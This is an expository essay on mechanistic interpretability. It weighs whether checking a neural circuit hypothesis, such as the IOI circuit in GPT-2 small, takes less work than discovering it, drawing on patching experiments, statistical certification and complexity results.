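# Whether checking a neural circuit hypothesis is cheaper than discovering it

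## What a circuit hypothesis claims and how it is tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. This needs study because developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A common type of explanation is a circuit hypothesis, the claim that a certain subset of the network's components, called the circuit, produces a certain behaviour. Often, the hypothesis also includes a role for each component.

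Researchers have to find such a hypothesis (discovery) and then test it (checking). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a practical guide by Heimersheim and Nanda, describes the two as different modes of work. In exploratory mode, a researcher intervenes on components one at a time to see which ones matter. In confirmatory mode, the researcher intervenes on many at once to see whether the proposed circuit includes everything the task needs. On one view, checking takes much less work than discovery, since a few targeted interventions can confirm what took a long search to find. Others reply that some claims in a circuit hypothesis, especially the claim that nothing has been left out, can take nearly as much work to check as the hypothesis took to discover.

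### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, including GPT-2 small, the example used throughout, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list, called the "residual stream", is a running total that every later component reads and adds to.

The components are of two main kinds. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At the last word, for instance, it can fetch information from a name several words back. Its "attention" to an earlier position is how heavily it draws on that position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, so it has 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final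 position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probability the model gives it of being the next token.

One run of this kind, from text to scores, is a forward pass. It is the usual unit of computing cost in this field.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect-object identification (IOI). They built many such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The task remains a popular test case because, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026),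 the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and the experimenter can freely vary names, places and objects.

### Ablation and activation patching

In an intervention, a researcher changes an internal activation during a forward pass and observes the effect on the output. The two most important interventions here are ablation and activation patching.

Ablation removes a component's information. Suppose a researcher suspects that a head in layer 9 carries "Mary" to the end of the sentence. She runs the model as usual up to that head, overwrites the head's output, and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered total. If the logit difference drops, the head was contributing. The choice of replacement can affect the result. Zero is the simplest option, but Wang and colleagues found it noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average level of what they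 receive. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names ("When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to"). This average preserves the information that a name appears in this position, but erases which name it is and that one name occurred twice.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay it out as three forward passes, which on the IOI sentence go like this:

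1. Run the model on the original ("clean") sentence and store the output of every head.
2. Run it on a corrupted sentence with the opposite answer. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" does the job, since the right continuation is now "John".
3. Run the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one head's output with the value stored in step 1.

If the model's preference shifts back towards "Mary" in the third run, the head carries information about the difference between the two sentences. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original preference. The test can only detect heads whose output differs between the two sentences. A head that only signals that a name comes next has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the head is important.

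Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary to maintain it. Neither result implies the other. Corrupting one head has no visible effect if a second head can do the same job alone, and restoring one head has no visible effect if the job requires both.

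### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes.

| Class of head | Number | Stated role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before |
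| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to signal the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Push against the name that the name movers favour |
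| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

They found these heads by working backwards from the output, looking first for heads that affect it directly, then for heads that affect those, and so on. For this they devised path patching, a finer version of patching that changes only a head's influence on one chosen later component. It takes four forward passes per pair of sentences, and they averaged over more than 200 pairs. The extra effort seems to have been necessary, because when Zhang and Nanda later tried plain patching on every head, with logit difference as the measure, it flagged only one of the three name movers.

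To check that they had missed nothing, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads had taken over the copying.

That episode helps to explain why they judged the circuit by three criteria. Faithfulness is how well the circuit performs the task with everything else ablated. Completeness means that the circuit leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour (the strict version also compares the circuit with the full network after removing each possible subset of the circuit's parts from both). Minimality means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. Faithfulness is not enough on its own because a network might have two identical circuits running side by side, either of which can do the task. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful but would leave out half of the explanation.

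### Four claims in one hypothesis

"These 26 heads perform IOI" can mean at least four things: that the heads are sufficient for the task, that every one of them is needed, that nothing outside the set matters, and that each head plays its stated role. People often conflate these claims, but they differ in logical form and therefore in what a single experiment can show.

An existential claim asserts that something with a given property exists, and one example proves it. A universal claim asserts that every member of a class has a property, or that none does. One counterexample refutes it, but one favourable case doesn't prove it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies "at most k heads suffice" as existential and "no smaller set suffices" as universal. A claim can also be about one named object, and then there is nothing to search through.

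**This set suffices.** This claim is about one named circuit, so a single experiment can test it directly. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, run the task on a batch of prompts, and compare the result with the full model's. For the IOI circuit, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. A good result also establishes that some circuit of this size suffices, but not that this circuit is the only one. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference differed from the full model's by only 0.1.

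Testing a circuit also requires deciding how closely it must match the full model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, required that the circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often, and the IOI circuit failed this test. However, it was more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is not an arbitrary subset of the model.

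The word "suffices" also covers two different tests. He et al. found that three heads of GPT-2 small suffice for IOI, and that no single head or pair does. This doesn't conflict with the 26 heads in Wang et al.'s circuit. He et al. transplanted the heads' outputs at the last token from one run into another, left the rest of the network working, and tested whether the answer changed to match the first run's in more than 90% of cases. Three heads near the output can pass this test because their outputs already reflect what earlier heads computed. Wang et al. ablated everything outside their circuit, so the circuit had to do those earlier computations itself.

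**Every part of it is needed.** This claim covers each of the circuit's 26 heads, so a single dispensable head refutes it. Redundancy makes the claim hard to test, because a backup head looks dispensable as long as the heads it backs up are working. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed themselves to remove other heads before testing whether a given head made a difference. For one backup head in layer 9, they had to remove all the name movers and negative heads first. Removing the backup head then lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's value. Every head passed this test, some barely, and for some heads the researchers had to choose carefully which others to remove first.

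Shi and colleagues used a stricter test, in which they removed single connections from the otherwise intact circuit and compared the damage with that from removing connections they had added at random. The IOI circuit is not minimal by this test, and they could delete about 20% of its connections with little loss of faithfulness. A component that serves only as a backup can pass Wang and colleagues' test and fail this one, so anyone who calls a component "needed" has to say what else is still in place.

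**Nothing outside the circuit matters.** This claim is also universal, so one experiment can refute it. For the IOI circuit, it covers the 118 heads left out, singly and in combination. Shi and colleagues knocked out the whole IOI circuit and found that the remaining model's performance was still not independent of the full model's, which suggests that some information relevant to the task lies outside the circuit.

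Confirmation is harder. Ablating all the outside components in one run measures only their net effect, and helpful and harmful ones can cancel out. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the same three criteria to newer models, found that removing unnamed heads in the late layers improved performance, because on balance those heads were reducing it. A test that looked only for a drop in performance would have missed these heads, though they plainly mattered. Ablating components one by one avoids this cancelling but misses backup components. A null result also holds only for the prompts and ablation used. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that an ablation result supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the evaluated prompts, but does not yet identify a unique location for the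 behaviour.

The result of a circuit test also depends on which components count as outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers untouched in their circuit tests. In a separate experiment, they ablated all the MLP layers except the first, and the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Their circuit is therefore complete at most with respect to attention heads.

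**Each part plays the stated role.** The hypothesis makes one such claim for each named part, and none of the three criteria tests these claims. Swapping the labels "duplicate token" and "name mover" in the table above would not change any score for faithfulness, completeness or minimality. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have to invent a custom experiment for each role, and usually go through several rounds of guessing and testing.

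To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues took the model's internal state at a name, computed what each head would write if it attended only to that name, and checked whether the name was among the five top-scoring tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is good evidence of copying. A head's role can also depend on context. Earlier work had described induction heads as helping to predict the next token in a repeated sequence, while in the IOI circuit they help to signal where the first "John" stood.

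### Three kinds of cost

The most obvious requirement is compute for forward passes. One intervention typically takes one pass, so testing N components one at a time takes about N passes per prompt, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*. Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments averaged results over 500 prompts. At that number, one sweep of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 72,000 patched runs, plus 1,000 unpatched ones. This is little compute for such a small model, but a larger model has more components, and each pass takes more compute.

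Researcher hours are harder to count and possibly more important. Sharkey and colleagues attribute the field's poor record on validation to how much time and cognitive labour it takes. The IOI researchers, for example, list further checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time.

The amount of work also depends on how many hypotheses someone must try. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 possible sets. Mueller and colleagues call this a combinatorial explosion, and it makes an exhaustive search over sets intractable. This makes discovery harder because it requires picking one set out of all these, but it makes checking harder only when the claim is universal over a large class.

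The tests that require the most computing need not require the most thought. Testing whether a head copies names takes little computing, but somebody has to think of the test. Ruling out every pair of heads takes a great many forward passes but hardly any thought. Whether checking takes fewer resources than discovery therefore depends on the resource and the claim in question.

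## The argument that checking is cheaper than discovery

People who expect circuit hypotheses to be easy to check usually start from the general principle that work is easier to evaluate than to produce. If that holds for circuits, a researcher given a list of attention heads and a claim about them can test the claim with a modest number of forward passes, however long it took someone else to compile the list.

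### The general principle

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) argued that checking is easier than discovery, using the example of a bug in a large code base. Finding the bug may require reading all the code, but if somebody points to a line and supplies an input on which it fails, a programmer only has to look there to confirm the bug. Similarly, a spectator can tell who won a match without being able to play at that level. Leike acknowledged some exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend).

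A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP, but most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap between checking and solving from a factual one, in which recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it. Circuit discovery resembles the computational case, because much of its difficulty comes from the number of candidate circuits.

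Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds a similar and perhaps stronger view. John Wentworth (2024), who rejects this view, writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, so people can delegate hard problems and check the results. The argument here depends only on checking being easier than producing, which is different from checking being easy. A commenter on Wentworth's post stated this comparison more carefully, saying that in many important conditions, evaluating something takes less work than generating something of the same complexity. For circuits, this means comparing the effort of checking a 26-head circuit with the effort of finding all 26 heads, not just one.

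According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), studies of language models mostly agree that checking an answer is easier than producing one, and developers rely on this when they have a model write many answers and then select the best. The measured gap can be modest. In an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o either solved 181 mathematics problems itself or judged a much smaller model's solutions. Accuracy was the same, but GPT-4o used 2.5 times as many tokens per problem when solving (483) as when judging (193). These counts exclude the smaller model's tokens.

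The principle fails for some tasks, so its defenders need to say where it holds. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, sorts tasks by how checking compares with solving. A sudoku takes many attempts to solve but is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Some claims take far longer to check than to state. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Wei puts many scientific hypotheses in this last group.

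A hypothesis about a diet is slow to check because the experiment is slow. Circuit hypotheses are also scientific hypotheses, but an experiment on a neural network can take a single forward pass, and the researcher can repeat it on as many inputs as she likes. Wei lists five properties that make a task checkable enough to train an AI on: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with the quality of the solution, and solutions are graded on a continuous scale. A faithfulness score is quick to compute, can be run on many prompts in parallel, and gives a graded result, but it is much less certain that the score correlates closely with the quality of an explanation.

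Wei also observes that preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest. Wang and colleagues did this kind of preparation for the IOI task when they wrote the sentence templates and chose the score, and later researchers have reused both on other proposed circuits. But somebody has to do that work for each new behaviour, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* classes specifying an acceptable answer as a form of generation.

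Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defended a more qualified version of the argument in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. He thinks the easiest research to evaluate is work that tries to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. He considers ordinary empirical science harder to evaluate, but notes that experiments and predictions constrain it and that people have a good record of telling good work from bad. He is least confident about evaluating conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements last a long time. Leike (2026) wrote similarly on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

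Carlsmith classes interpretability as empirical research and names circuit analysis as work that automated researchers could do on a far larger scale. He says neuroscientists have a harder time making progress because their experimental access to the brain is limited. A researcher studying a neural network can read and overwrite every activation. But a circuit hypothesis can mix his categories by combining a numerical claim, such as "restoring these heads recovers 90% of the logit difference", with one that takes some interpretation, such as "this head is a name mover".

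### One candidate against half a million

GPT-2 small has 487,344 possible sets of three heads, and a researcher who knows only that one of these sets carries the answer may have to test them all. Once three heads have been named, such as those He and colleagues found, checking them takes one experiment, repeated over enough prompts to average out the differences between sentences.

The gap widens quickly as the circuit gets larger. There are about 3 × 10^28 possible sets of 26 heads, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but testing the faithfulness of one set still takes only one experiment per prompt.

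Nobody searches for circuits by trying every set, so these counts exaggerate the real difference. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) starts at the output, overwrites one component or connection at a time, reruns the model, and follows the important connections backwards. The compute it needs depends on the number of connections it tries, not the number of subsets. Some later methods need even less. *MechRL* (2026) reports about 2,500 passes for a trained search policy, and describes selecting connections from precomputed scores as taking effectively no compute.

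Causal inference, the study of how to recover cause and effect from data, has an exact result on a similar comparison. Researchers often draw a system as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Observation alone can show which variables are linked, but it may not show which way every arrow points. Forcing a variable to a chosen value, called an intervention, reveals the direction of the arrows that touch it. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) compares the number of interventions needed to confirm a proposed graph with the number needed to find the right one. Finding the graph never takes fewer, because any interventions that single out the true graph would also have confirmed it. The paper also gives a search method that needs at most about log n times as many interventions as confirming the graph, where n is the number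 of variables.

Suppose all the arrows in a chain of 1,000 variables run outwards from one unknown source. If an expert names the source, a single intervention on it confirms the whole graph. The intervention shows that the arrows on both sides point away from the source, and the remaining arrows must continue in the same direction, because two arrows pointing into the same variable would have shown up in the observational data. Without the expert, an intervention in the middle of the chain shows only which side the source is on, so finding the source takes about ten interventions, each halving the part of the chain left to search.

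This is good evidence that checking can take less work than discovery even when the claim covers every arrow in the graph. But the advantage is about ten to one, far less than half a million to one. A search also needs fewer experiments if each one can act on many variables at once. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a 2005 result by Eberhardt and colleagues that log₂ N + 1 such experiments are enough to identify all causal relations among N variables, or about 11 for 1,000 variables.

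The parallel with circuits is loose. Choo and colleagues assume perfect interventions, unlimited data and no hidden causes. A researcher studying a transformer also has a different question. She already knows which way information can flow and wants to know which connections matter for a behaviour.

In practice, researchers check a circuit with a short series of experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the pattern that counts as strong evidence: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. None of these experiments requires testing every other circuit that might have been proposed. Heimersheim and Nanda add that prompts for confirmation should vary everything the hypothesis covers, whereas narrow variations work better for exploration. A confirmatory test therefore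 needs more varied prompts than a single step of the search, but far fewer interventions than the whole search.

### How many runs a check takes

Suppose that each run produces a score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of the logit difference that a patch restores. The researcher wants to know the average over all prompts of a certain kind, but she can only measure the average over n prompts drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, limits the chance that the two averages differ by more than a margin e:

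probability of a larger error ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²)

To keep this chance at or below d, she needs 2 exp(−2ne²) ≤ d. Dividing by 2 and taking natural logarithms gives −2ne² ≤ log(d/2), and rearranging gives

n ≥ log(2/d) / (2e²)

For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, 738 runs are enough, because log(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8.

The formula doesn't depend on the network, so a larger model needs more compute per run but not more runs. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of runs from 738 to 18,445, while lowering the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% raises it only from 738 to 1,521.

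Measuring every triple of heads in GPT-2 small at the original precision would take about 360 million runs, and even that is too few for a reliable search. If each of the 487,344 estimates has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than the margin, about 24,000 of them could be, and the triple that looks best may do so only by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of triples. Each triple then needs 3,358 runs, for a total of about 1.6 billion.

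Checking a single named triple doesn't require this correction if the prompts used for the check weren't also used to select the triple. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses separate prompts for search and verification. The search stage ranks internal components. The verification stage tests circuits made from progressively more of the top-ranked components and keeps the smallest one that passes. A ranking of N components gives at most N circuits to test, compared with 2^N possible subsets.

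### Certifying a score

Hoeffding's formula assumes that the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, people watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes a good result by chance more likely. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a method for circuit experiments that accounts for this kind of stopping.

The researcher first states which average she wants to estimate, known as the estimand. Asiaee writes it as

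θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated distribution of inputs, I is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution of interventions, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For activation patching, the score is the recovery:

Y = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit difference in the corresponding run, and results below 0 are set to 0 and those above 1 to 1. For a simplified network, such as one with some units removed, Asiaee instead measures fidelity, which is how much the simplified network agrees with the original under matching interventions.

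The method then replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each run. The probability that all of them contain the true average is at least 1 − d, so the researcher can look after every run and stop whenever she likes. The simplest version allots 6d/(π²n²) of the permitted error to look number n, and these parts add up to d. For a margin of 0.05 and a 5% chance of error, allowing for these repeated looks raises the number of runs from 738 to about 4,200.

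A second version, based on betting, usually needs far fewer runs. It assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value m of the true average. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets before every run on whether the score will fall above or below m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/d dollars is at most d. At d = 0.05, the researcher can rule out m once its gambler has 20 dollars. When scores vary little from run to run, the gamblers assigned to wrong values win quickly, so the interval shrinks fast. After 2,000 runs on the IOI task, the margin was about 0.005 with betting and 0.070 with the simpler version.

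Asiaee tested IOI circuits of several sizes in GPT-2 small by restoring their heads' clean activations in a corrupted run. The certificates below all have a 5% chance of error.

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Runs to certify 0.90, simple version | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
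| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The betting method took 102 runs to certify that the 13-head circuit's recovery was above 0.90, and 357 to certify that it was above 0.95. Each score compares three forward passes (clean, corrupted and patched), so 102 runs take about 300 passes. One sweep of the model's 144 heads over 500 prompts takes 72,000 patched runs, although fewer prompts could be enough for a search. A sweep is also only one step in a search. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, notes that researchers usually repeat their patches across layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

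The number of runs required for a certificate depends mostly on how far the true score lies from the threshold. The seven-head circuit recovers 0.959 on average, barely above the threshold of 0.95, so it took 1,545 runs to establish the difference.

These numbers are strong evidence that a recovery claim takes little work to check, but weaker evidence that the circuit is a good explanation. Three name movers alone recover 0.964, and ten further heads add only 0.008. Patched heads near the output already carry the effects of earlier heads, so a test that gives nearly the same score to the last step alone and to a longer circuit cannot show that the earlier steps are right.

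Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier raise a related problem. The network recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee reduced this layer in four ways, then swapped some of the remaining units' activations for their values on a different image. The experiments tested whether the reduced and original networks still gave the same answer after the same swaps. Each unit was swapped with probability p, which sets how severe the test is.

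At p = 0.5, none of the networks with units removed reached a fidelity of 0.90, and the best scored 0.689. At p = 0.1, a milder test, several did. The best network with half the units kept those whose activations varied most. It scored 0.990 and needed only 64 runs to certify 0.90. But a network that kept a random half of the units also passed, with a score of 0.954 after 249 runs, so passing the milder test isn't evidence that someone has picked the right units.

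The choice of score also mattered, but only under the severe test. At p = 0.5, Asiaee measured one network's fidelity as 0.674 by counting matching predictions and 0.578 by comparing the full output probabilities. At p = 0.2 and below, the results from the different measures were statistically indistinguishable.

Rejecting a poor candidate also took few runs. For a reduced network with a fidelity of about 0.55, it took a median of 88 runs to show that its true fidelity was below 0.70. A borderline case, with a fidelity of about 0.92 against a threshold of 0.90, took a median of 1,217 runs. Concentrating the runs on suspected weak points did not help in either case, and it raised the median for the borderline case to 1,708 with one sampling rule and 3,800 with another.

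Asiaee acknowledges that the method solves only an estimation problem. It measures a chosen score accurately for a chosen set of inputs and interventions, but does not establish that the score captures the mechanism. Asiaee also suggests using the same intervals during discovery to drop weak candidates early. Reducing the work of checking would then reduce the work of searching too, and the gap between them might not grow.

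### Tests that need no search

A recovery score only tests whether a set of components is sufficient to restore a behaviour. In 2024, Shi and colleagues devised tests for other parts of a circuit hypothesis. Unlike the completeness and minimality criteria of Wang and colleagues, none of these tests requires a search over circuits.

The IOI circuit's failures were on the three strict tests: equivalence (the circuit performs as well as the model), independence (removing it removes all the relevant information) and minimality (every connection matters). The researchers applied these tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, meaning programmers had written the algorithm and compiled it into a transformer, so the right answer was known. The other four came from earlier research on trained models.

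| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Reverse a sequence; compute the proportion of a token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Predict the next variable name in a description of Python code | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Name the indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
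| Greater-Than | Complete a range of years with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. Of the other four circuits, the two that pass any test come from toy transformers, while the two that pass none, IOI and Greater-Than, come from GPT-2 small. Simple networks may therefore be easier to explain fully, although four circuits are too few to tell.

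The workload was moderate and predictable. To test minimality, the researchers sampled 10,000 random connections for comparison with each of the two GPT-2 circuits, and 1,000 for each of the others. They then tested each connection in the circuit separately, so the number of tests grows with the size of the circuit, not with the number of its subsets. They also released the tests as a software package, which saves later researchers much of the preparation.

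These tests found defects in published work. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit without making it less faithful. This supports the claim that checking takes less effort than discovery, since the original researchers had put a good deal of effort into finding these circuits and the later tests needed no new search.

The circuits still have some value despite these failures. In a looser test, the Induction and Docstring circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 30% of their models' connections. Removing any of the four circuits also damaged its model more than removing a random set of the same size from the rest of the model.

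But when the researchers ran this removal test on the IOI and Greater-Than circuits, replacing activations with values from corrupted prompts, removing the whole model did less damage than removing just the circuit. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

Passing the strict tests is also weaker evidence than failing them. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data provide no significant evidence against it, and small samples rarely provide such evidence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference. Without that rate, a researcher can't tell whether a quick pass reflects a good circuit or too little data.

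## The argument that checking can cost as much as discovery

Wentworth thinks the principle that checking is easier than solving is much weaker than it sounds. He says people often believe it because they are thinking of problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Those examples support the principle only for problems where checking is easy. Whether a circuit hypothesis is easy to check depends on its content.

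### A program that halts

Wentworth's counterexample is about computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop instead of running forever. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a single word will do. But checking whether a program halts is impossible in general, because no algorithm can decide this correctly for every program.

The best reply in the comments was that someone who asks for a halting program only has to check the particular program she receives, not an arbitrary one. If it prints a word and stops, she can see that it halts. The example would matter only if some particular program were easier to write than to check. She can also refuse any program that doesn't obviously halt, or ask for a proof that it does. Another commenter offered a better example, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes produces such a number at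 once, while recognising one seems to require factoring it. But that difficulty also disappears if the producer supplies the two primes.

This reply answers the halting example and also applies to circuits, because a circuit hypothesis concerns one network and one list of components. Wentworth responded that the difficulty comes from having to cover every possible input, especially when somebody may be trying to fool the checker. He argued that reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He also suspected a selection effect, in which people tend to outsource work that is easy to check, so such work looks more common in everyday experience than it is.

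His critic replied that a correct report of a security flaw is easy to confirm, which is much the same point as Leike's example of the bug. A third participant objected that fixing each reported flaw never gives anyone a reason to trust that no flaws remain. Both points are right, because confirming that a particular flaw exists is a different task from showing that there are none.

If the search that produced an answer also proved it correct, a checker can repeat the search, so checking need not take more work than discovery. But circuit searches seldom prove that much. A fast search may return a list of heads without showing that nothing else matters, and showing that afterwards could take far more work than the search did.

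### NP, coNP and Sigma-2

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. For a network of n neurons, a method takes polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Trying every subset of the neurons takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra neuron doubles the work. Three classes of yes-or-no question matter here. In what follows, M(x) is the network's output on input x, and C(x) is the output of a circuit C with everything else in the network ablated.

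A question is in **NP** if every "yes" answer has a short proof that someone can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a network M contains a circuit C of at most 20 neurons that gives the same output as M on a given input x (C(x) = M(x)). If it does, a researcher can prove it by naming the neurons, and anyone can check the proof by running them on x.

For a question in **coNP**, a "no" answer has a short proof. One example is whether a network's output on a given input stays the same no matter which five neurons someone removes. To prove the answer is "no", it is enough to name five neurons whose removal changes the output, which can be checked in one run. A "yes" generally has no similarly short proof, because it is a claim about every set of five.

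**Sigma-2**, written Σ₂, combines the two. An example is the claim that a network M contains a circuit C of at most 20 neurons that gives the same output as the full network on every input. Formally, there is a C such that, for every x, C(x) = M(x). Even after someone names the neurons, they still have to show that the circuit works on every input. A chess puzzle has a similar form, in that some move must win whatever the opponent replies.

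A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for the whole class. A problem that meets only the second condition is hard for the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for the complete problems of any of these three classes.

### Circuits for one input and for every input

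*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies these classes to circuit discovery. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, the simple networks that also make up the MLP layers of a transformer, and treats each neuron as a component. Removing a neuron means setting its output to zero. A claim is local if it concerns given inputs and global if it concerns every possible input.

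The basic problem is to find a circuit C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x), where M is the full network and x is one given input, or to report that none exists. This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the full network, so this result supports the view that checking takes less computation than discovery.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a network. The problem is to decide whether a group of people contains k people who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if the neurons for both people are present. The output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons fire, which is the number of pairs among k people. For k = 3, a circuit of eight neurons (the input, the output, three people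 and three pairs) can make the output fire only if those three people all know one another. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly, and nobody has a method that does so for large k.

The network in this proof has only four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove it either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest in percentage terms as the user likes. But the local problem is NP-complete, so researchers can translate it into satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some setting of true-or-false variables makes a logical formula true. Programs that solve satisfiability problems often work reasonably well in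 practice.

Requiring the circuit to match the network on every input makes the problem Σ₂-complete. Even a researcher who is given the right circuit must still confirm that it never disagrees with the network, which is itself a hard problem. A network with 30 yes-or-no inputs has about a billion input combinations to try.

A short construction shows that this check is itself coNP-complete. It starts with a network that computes a logical formula and adds one neuron that forces the output to 1 on every input. The proposed circuit is the network without that neuron. It matches the full network on every input exactly when the formula is true for every setting of its variables, and deciding whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem.

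Computer scientists expect finding a global circuit to be harder than checking one, because finding is Σ₂-complete and checking is coNP-complete. But both are intractable in the worst case, whereas checking a circuit for a single input is easy. Software called a formal verifier can sometimes prove that a particular network behaves as claimed on every input in a range, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

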